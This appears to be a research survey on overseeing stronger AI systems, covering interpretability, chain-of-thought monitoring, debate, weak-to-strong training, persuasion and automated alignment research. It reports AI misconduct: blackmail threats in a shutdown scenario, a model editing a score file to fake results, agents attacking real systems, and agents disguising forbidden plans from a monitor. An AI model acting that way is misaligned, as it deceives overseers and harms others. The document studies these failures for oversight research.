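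Huh and colleagues' main measurement used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a long list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. The researchers then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counted how many were the same. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. The researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

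#### The Aristotelian revision

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size explains part of the reported trend. Wider models represent each item with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even when the data are unrelated. Deeper models have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match among all pairs of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance.

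Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which picture and recalculating the score. They then set zero at the level that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Ability therefore accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in similarity before the correction and 20 per cent after it. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This figure describes how closely similarity rose with ability, not the share of neighbours on which the models agreed. The models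 didn't agree on the exact distances between neighbours. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the whole arrangement.

#### A larger collection of pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 pictures are too few to support even the weaker hypothesis. If a collection contains only two cars, the vision model and the language model will probably both pick one as the nearest neighbour of the other, because nothing else is closer. With millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. In their tests, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every dozen items. Two models of the same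 kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

In another test, language models received much longer captions for pictures from a thousand categories. Their agreement with vision models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, so missing detail explains only part of the gap. The table shows how closely vision and language models agreed, as a share of the agreement between two good vision models.

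| What the measure compares | Share reached | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The main ways in which items vary | 83–92% | 8–17% |
| The ranking of all distances between items | 51–58% | 42–49% |
| The ranking of distances within one category | 77–85% | 15–23% |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. The last row of the table does not fit this conclusion well. It covers distances within a category, the finest detail in the table, yet agreement on these came closer to its ceiling than agreement on all distances together did.

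#### Why the studies disagree

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the studies reach different conclusions largely because some use stricter tests than others. Two maps, for example, can agree on which towns are neighbours and still disagree on every distance. A larger collection also makes the test stricter, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million cover a much smaller region than its ten nearest among 1,024. This accounts for at least part of the fall in the score.

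Shi and colleagues also found that the shuffling correction can remove a trend. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence on the whole map remains an open question, which seems right given how much the answer depends on the method.

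Agreement between models doesn't settle what their representations are about either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal pattern appears for horses and also for cows on a dark night, it might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't show which of these it means.

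More importantly for oversight, these studies compare models with other models rather than with people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction for which no human has a concept. A low similarity score between a vision model and a language model also doesn't show that either is far from people, who both see and use language. Huh and colleagues do cite studies in which activity in neural networks partly matched activity in human and animal brains, and others in which models and people gave similar judgments of how alike pictures were. They also warn that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, so current models may resemble people more than other possible designs would.

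### Putting internal activity into words

A more direct way to test how familiar a model's workings are is to try to describe them in ordinary language. Researchers at Anthropic did this with a method called the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out in full. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. To find these patterns, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity *h* at one layer would affect the final layer, and average the result over a thousand passages:

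J = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer).

The averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from the activity's effect in one particular passage. The researchers call these patterns together the J-space. At any point in a text, they can list the words whose patterns are most active.

Words can appear in the J-space without appearing in the question or the answer. When the researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space. They replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

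The lens can only return words, so it isn't surprising that people can read its output. The swaps are better evidence, because they show that the model reasons with these patterns. When the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions roughly as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

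According to Anthropic, the J-space can hold only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than nine tenths of the model's internal activity takes place outside it. The lens does not explain that activity. It is also limited to single tokens, though many concepts take several, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

The remaining nine tenths may not be alien. Much of it seems to handle grammar and other practised skills, and people can't describe how they parse a sentence either. But it also contains knowledge that the J-space can misrepresent. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote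 fluent Spanish, where someone reading only the J-space would have expected French.

Natural-language autoencoders test the same thing by turning a pattern of activity into a written description, then trying to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Pierucci and colleagues explain that the quality of the reconstruction measures how much information survives the translation. If the reconstruction recovered 70 per cent of the variation in the activity, for instance, the description would have left out 30 per cent.

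Even if the reconstruction is good, people may not understand the description as the machine does, because networks can come to use words in their own way. Kottur and colleagues found that AI agents trained to cooperate could solve their task almost perfectly using a code that people could hardly interpret. In a stronger test, people would use the descriptions to predict what the model will do next.

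### Features that nobody can name

Interpretability researchers may find familiar concepts partly because they look for them. To locate "refusal" inside a model, they usually start with examples of refusal. Even with methods that need no labels, they tend to judge the results by whether people can name what the methods find. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens, and suggest that researchers have been looking in the wrong places.

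They therefore separate locating a feature from saying what it means. To locate one, a researcher would:

1. find a pattern of activity that recurs across many different texts,
2. strengthen or remove it, and check that this changes the model's behaviour in a specific way that random changes of the same size don't, and
3. repeat the test on new texts with the method fixed in advance.

The second step is necessary because a feature can match a familiar concept and still have little effect on the model's behavior. Menon and colleagues found such features in models trained on artificial languages. None of the three steps requires naming the feature.

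Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "A broken expectation" roughly describes all three, but the feature might represent something more exact. This and their other examples of alien concepts are hypothetical. They propose a way to search for such concepts but don't show that any model has one.

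Smell may be the nearest real case. A model called the Principal Odor Map arranges molecules by how their smells relate to each other, and the same arrangement predicts how receptors and nerves respond in distantly related animals. English has few words for the differences between these smells, but people can smell many of them, so they seem to lack the vocabulary more than the concepts.

Failure to name a feature also doesn't show that no human could ever understand it, because someone may later think of the right concept. Researchers could still measure how much the best available description explains by giving it to people and asking them to predict whether the feature will be active in new passages. If guessing is right 50 per cent of the time and people with the description are right 90 per cent of the time, the description closes four fifths of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction.

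#### What the counting argument leaves open

Pierucci and colleagues accept that their counting argument doesn't show that any model uses the properties that have no finite description. They also accept that most of these properties are arbitrary groupings of internal states. For real models, which are finite, they argue instead from how long the descriptions are.

Suppose part of a model consists of 300 switches. It has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, and every way of sorting those states into two groups is a possible property. For nearly all of these properties, even the shortest description would be about as long as a list with one entry per state, which would have more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe.

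But a model of ordinary size could not use such a property. A model draws distinctions using its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so the weights and the short program that runs them together describe every distinction it can draw. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights fits into 200 gigabytes, which is a lot to read but far less than 10⁹⁰ entries. Oversight depends on whether each distinction also has a description short enough for a person to grasp, and counting possible properties can't settle that.

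### Persona or shoggoth

To find out whether a model's goals are alien, researchers first have to decide whose goals to study. The persona selection model implies studying the goals of the Assistant, while the shoggoth view implies studying those of the network that plays it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah treat the shoggoth view as one extreme in a range of possibilities, so a view between the two may be correct.

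The two views predict different results when the character changes. If only the character has aims, a network that plays a pirate should have a pirate's aims and no others. If something else plays the roles, some aim should persist across all of them and affect behaviour in ways that no character's personality explains. Researchers could look for such an aim by comparing what drives a model's behaviour across many characters, or by studying the network that pretraining produces, before developers train it to be the Assistant.

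Anthropic compared Claude's J-space after pretraining with its J-space after later training. After pretraining, the J-space mostly contains what the network needs to predict the text. Later training adds what look like Claude's own reactions. In one example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to realise the danger. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the finished model's J-space while it is still reading the message, whereas in the pretrained network they appear only once it begins to write a reply.

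When Claude plays another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear in its J-space at the start of each turn. Something behind the role seems to keep track of the performance, but the appearance of "disclaimer" makes it look very much like the Assistant. This fits the persona selection model better than the shoggoth view, but it isn't strong evidence because the lens finds only what a model is ready to put into words. An inscrutable agent might be at work in the other nine tenths of the activity.

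Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' choices are coherent enough to fit a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. But as Pierucci and colleagues note, such a formula summarises the choices without identifying what produces them. It therefore can't show whether they come from a stable character or a hidden agent, since both could choose consistently.

Another Anthropic experiment shows why good behaviour isn't decisive evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and his plan to shut the assistant down. The model never threatened to blackmail him, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on treating the scene as staged, although suppressing the patterns may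 also have disrupted the model in other ways.

Blackmail to avoid dismissal is a crime that people commit too. Anthropic also studied a model deliberately trained in a way that led it to write sabotaged code. Its J-space contained "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" even when it handled ordinary requests. People can recognise both kinds of misconduct, so a model can be dangerous without having alien goals.

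### How readable chains of thought are

For most overseers, the easiest way to see what a model is doing is to read its chain of thought. Pachocki reports that this kind of monitoring is becoming less effective. This could be because the chain of thought is worded unclearly, leaves out important steps, or has little to do with why the model acts as it does, even if it is clear.

Models can leave steps of their reasoning out of what they write. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space, but it wrote only the sentence. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false figures, the word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space. A monitor that reads only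 text can miss such signals, even if the text is in plain English.

A clearly written chain of thought can also be misleading. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cases in which its models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but faulty test equipment let them reach other organisations' real systems. Pierucci and colleagues recount that one model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making this evidence clearer didn't reliably stop the model's attacks. Anthropic revised its first interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude believed from its chain of thought alone. Its interpretability work also found weak evidence that the models' statements were sometimes more confident than their internal state, or inconsistent with it. Someone who took the chain of thought at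 face value might have concluded that the model attacked real systems only because it sincerely believed they were simulated.

Written reasoning can still influence what a model does. Schoen and colleagues tested models for covert actions such as deliberate rule-breaking, and found that explicit reasoning about being in a test could reduce these actions and that removing the reasoning could increase them. A chain of thought is therefore useful evidence, even if incomplete. It also follows that a model may behave better in a test than in use because it recognises the test.

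The amount of text is a simpler problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the research organisation METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Many were extremely long, and the volume made it harder to reconstruct what had happened. If the transcripts averaged 100,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than four years of full-time work to finish. Overseers would have to rely on searches, samples or another AI system's summary.

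Notes may also become harder to read as training continues. Lee, Cho and Kiela trained agents to communicate in human language, then rewarded them only for success at a task. The agents' language drifted from ordinary usage unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning. Those agents were much simpler than current reasoning models and were communicating with each other, so the study can't show how far current models' notes have drifted. But it suggests a drawback to OpenAI's policy of leaving the notes unjudged, because the company is then relying on habits learned from human text to keep them readable.

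## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system they judge

An overseer who can't follow a system's reasoning may still be able to tell whether its answers are right. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet, so researchers build smaller versions of the problem. They choose questions whose answers they know and give them to a strong system and a weaker overseer who hasn't seen the answers. The strong system answers or argues, the overseer gives a verdict, and the researchers count how many verdicts are right. They then compare that number with how well the overseer does alone or with simpler help.

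Researchers create the gap between overseer and system in different ways. Some let only the stronger side read the text the questions are about. Others use a small AI model as the overseer, or people with no expertise in the subject. An overseer who hasn't read the text mainly needs someone to quote the right passage, while one who lacks ability can have all the evidence and still not understand it. Lacking ability is closer to the position of a person judging a superintelligence.

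### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

If a company trains a superhuman model on human ratings, some of those ratings will be wrong, because the raters won't always understand what they are rating. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem at OpenAI with a small AI model in place of the human rater:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new questions, mistakes included.
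2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right, the large model trained on the small model's labels gets 72 per cent, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80 per cent. The PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 60 per cent. A PGR of zero means that the large model trained on the small model's labels did no better than the small model, and 100 per cent means that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

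A student model can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot in pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to show it which task to do. The teacher's mistakes can also be hard to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger students matched their teacher's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had trained both to imitate the teacher.

On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, typically recovered about half the gap. The researchers then rewarded the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

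The method did worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and with the same supervisor, stronger students recovered less. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before, helped in chess but made little difference to the language tasks. Results were worst when students had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. They usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. This is the most worrying finding, because companies use such predictions to train their assistants.

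Too much training on weak labels also makes the student less accurate. With unlimited data, the student would learn to copy its teacher exactly, and the PGR would fall to zero. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then dropped during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which the overseers of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

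#### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to explain the effect and reduce the remaining gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines theory with experiments, and traces the main limits to the weak model and to what training rewards. For tasks with numerical answers, it proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 units and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7. The theorem guarantees no gain for a student that copies its teacher exactly. Outside those assumptions, disagreement is not evidence of improvement, because the student may disagree by being wrong.

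The effect also occurs in models much simpler than large language models. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Medvedev and colleagues that it occurs in random feature networks, in which training adjusts only the last layer.

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in the earlier experiments still did worse than models trained on correct answers. It proposes a method for trusting some of the weak labels more than others. This makes sense, but it requires a way to tell which labels are correct, which is a large part of what the overseer didn't know.

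Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. A future model will have learned from human writing how people judge things, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 was also trained on many examples of people doing tasks like those in the experiment. A superhuman model's best abilities may be harder to bring out because it will have no examples of people doing superhuman work to learn from.

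### Debate with human judges

Debate gives the overseer an argument for each side. Its mathematical theory assumes near-ideal debaters and judges. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In most of these experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that many of the judges' mistakes with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence,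 which an opponent in a debate has a reason to quote.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate made them more accurate, while consultancy made them slightly less accurate. With consultancy, accuracy fell most, from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent, among people who started with mainstream beliefs and heard from a consultant who disagreed with them.

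Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the subject. They collected judgements from 507 people across five experiments.

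| Experiment | Kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

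The 16-point gain from debate in the second experiment is less impressive than it looks because the judges in that group started ten points behind those in the consultancy group, and below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of them could have improved by changing their answers at random. The final scores are a safer comparison, with debate about nine points ahead, though the debate judges still got more than four questions in ten wrong.

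After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement on the same subject, to see whether they had learned anything general. These judges got 58.4 per cent right, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing, so this is weak evidence that what they learned from the debate helped them with the new statement.

Combining several judges' votes and filtering verdicts by confidence both seem promising and easy to add. Groups of judges who voted without discussion did better than single judges, and discussing the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. Judges who felt surer were also right more often. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75 per cent, but only 28 per cent of verdicts met that threshold. An overseer could act on those verdicts and send the other cases for further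 review.

#### A handicapped consultant

Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. Suppose a consultant knows the right answer 90 per cent of the time. A judge who always agrees with it will be right 90 per cent of the time if it argues for the answer it believes, but only half the time if researchers toss a coin to decide which answer it defends. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and therefore judged less accurately. This shows that strong systems can persuade people of false answers, but the loss of accuracy comes partly from making an able adviser defend answers it would not have chosen.

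*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with a fairer baseline, in which one AI, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution to a weaker AI, the judge. Debate adds a critic that says whether it agrees. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic can't win just by revealing text hidden from the judge. The gap in ability between the models could be large. In one pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of a set of abstract puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent.

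The researchers tested five pairings of debater and judge on programming problems and puzzles, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly by improving recognition of wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

Debate helped only when both of the following held:

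- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it.

In one of the pairings that gained nothing, the judge checked the work in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31 per cent with a critic. It seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

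A single criticism produced nearly all the benefit of the full argument, and judges gave the same verdict with or without rebuttals in at least 94 per cent of cases. Someone who only wants a better verdict on one answer could save money by asking for one independent criticism. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, which the experiment didn't cover.

### AI judges and their mistakes

If AI judges could replace human ones, oversight would be much cheaper and could keep up with fast systems. Carro and colleagues had several AI models judge their debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, since at least one weaker AI did correct its judgements.

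The stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain from debate than people did. To make the test more like the one people took, Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to an assigned belief may just be following instructions.

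Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference to its accuracy. Using different models as judges mattered more. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 26 per cent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. A company that checks its model with several copies of one judge may therefore get agreement without greater accuracy.

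Judging gets harder once the debaters train to win. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI as the judge. The debaters became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what people wanted. Both results can be right, since debate may improve on current practice and still have weaknesses that a strong debater will find.

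### An Elo model of oversight

Few of these experiments show how success changes as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict the results of games. They called the overseer the Guard and the system that tries to defeat it the Houdini. If their ratings at a particular game are *G* and *H*, then

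P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins about 24 per cent of games, and one 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues distinguished a model's rating at a particular game from its general ability, which they measured using a website where people vote on chatbots' replies. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability to play a game at all, improves steadily beyond that point, and stops improving once it plays as well as possible. The rate of steady improvement matters for oversight because smarter models make the game safer if Guards gain more from extra ability than Houdinis do.

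They also studied nested oversight, in which people use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, and Guards have a 400-point head start. With a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and has a 9 per cent chance of winning. With two steps of 400, both games are even, and the chance of winning both is 25 per cent. Four steps of 200 raise the chance to about 33 per cent, but eight steps of 100 lower it to about 27 per cent because there are more chances to fail. If the Guards have no head start, a single step is best.

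Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of four games between AI models, then used the lines to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed against a system 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
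| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the least encouraging of the four because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The figure for hidden code seems to depend on extrapolating well beyond the data, since even the strongest models won hardly more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

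These numbers are therefore rough guides to how oversight might decline, not measured failure rates for real systems. In Wargames, for instance, another AI narrated the story and decided who had won. Still, the model shows that good odds on one occasion aren't enough. If oversight has a 1 per cent chance of failing each month, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to a half in less than six years.

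### AI that persuades better than experts

Most of these methods eventually rely on someone's judgement, so it matters how easily a strong AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again.

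AI changed opinions more than every group of humans did. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues they would argue about, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After further coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

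In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

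This last result counts against consultancy, where a person hears from one AI and has to decide whether to believe it. Its implications for debate are less clear, because an equally fluent opponent can answer each claim. Participants were also giving opinions on policy rather than answering a factual question with help, and some may have had good reasons to change their minds.

Limiting the length and speed of an AI's arguments would be an easy precaution, and Carro and colleagues already capped each turn at 100 words. Such a limit would remove the AI's advantage over champion debaters, but the AI would still be as persuasive as they are. The AI's effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A judge may therefore be harder to sway if they can wait before approving something, but this doesn't help when they have to decide the same day.

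### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also help correct bad behaviour in other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts, for which tests already existed. For each kind, five agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small model out of the behaviour. An agent proposed a method, a monitor checked its code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result.

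The score has the same form as the PGR, with perfect behaviour as the ceiling. If a model behaves well in 40 per cent of test cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from several tests for each behaviour by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no progress, so an agent couldn't get a good score by fixing one test and ignoring the rest.

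The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents didn't know about, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, and the agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. This is weak evidence of which side does better research, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

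They also had a slightly weaker model improve a stronger one, the arrangement that matters most for overseeing stronger systems. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were almost equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index.

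A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, for cheating. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that this model is worst at detecting, and the true rate could be higher.

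These results conflict less with Hackenburg and colleagues' than they first appear to, because the agents succeeded by raising scores on tests that people had chosen in advance and never had to convince a person that their work was good. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous where success depends on flawed human judgement, because mistakes can go unnoticed. AI help with alignment is therefore most trustworthy for faults that people already know how to measure. Somebody still has to discover the other faults, and an AI that argues persuasively that there are none could make that harder.

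### Larger gaps, unknown answers and hidden motives

The gaps in ability between overseer and system in these experiments are much smaller than the one that worries people. Burns and colleagues used models that differed enormously in computing power, but their strongest model, GPT-4, was far from superhuman. Several of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study could answer more than 80 per cent of the questions without any debate. Such a judge mostly needs help with details, so its success is weak evidence about a judge who can't even begin to solve the problem.

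The experiments are also limited to questions that somebody has already settled, because researchers need an answer key to tell whether debate helped. They can make the questions hard for the overseers by choosing non-experts, but they can't include questions that no human can answer. Researchers can plant errors in an AI system's real work to see whether overseers catch them, but the most advanced work may be unlike anything for which people already know the answer.

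Deception is the hardest part to reproduce. Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive the overseer, and debaters in most studies argue for whichever side they are assigned. A model with its own reason to deceive might behave differently, for example by being an excellent critic throughout testing but staying silent about one dangerous flaw in real use. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a method that works on these models could fail against a hostile one. The experiments can also underestimate an overseer, who might lose most games against a model told to deceive but do well with a strong system that is trying to be honest.

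## How people have adapted to superior machines and powerful institutions

Go and chess programs have been better than every human player for years, and people still play both games. The players' experience is good evidence of how humans respond to a machine that surpasses them, although the machine is better at only one task and nobody's safety depends on it.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, who said afterwards that its moves had made him question human creativity and realise he had to study more. Other professionals seem to have reached the same conclusion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position,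 they had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose its own move and estimate each side's chances. They then calculated a Decision Quality Index:

DQI = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move).

If the Go program KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 52 per cent, the human's move scores 97 per cent because it is three percentage points worse. Human players' scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

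Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it produced an opening sequence that nobody in their records had played before. Until 2016, novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move could add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

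Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too, as did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has left known sequences. Players also got better at responding when an opponent departed from the programs' preferred line.

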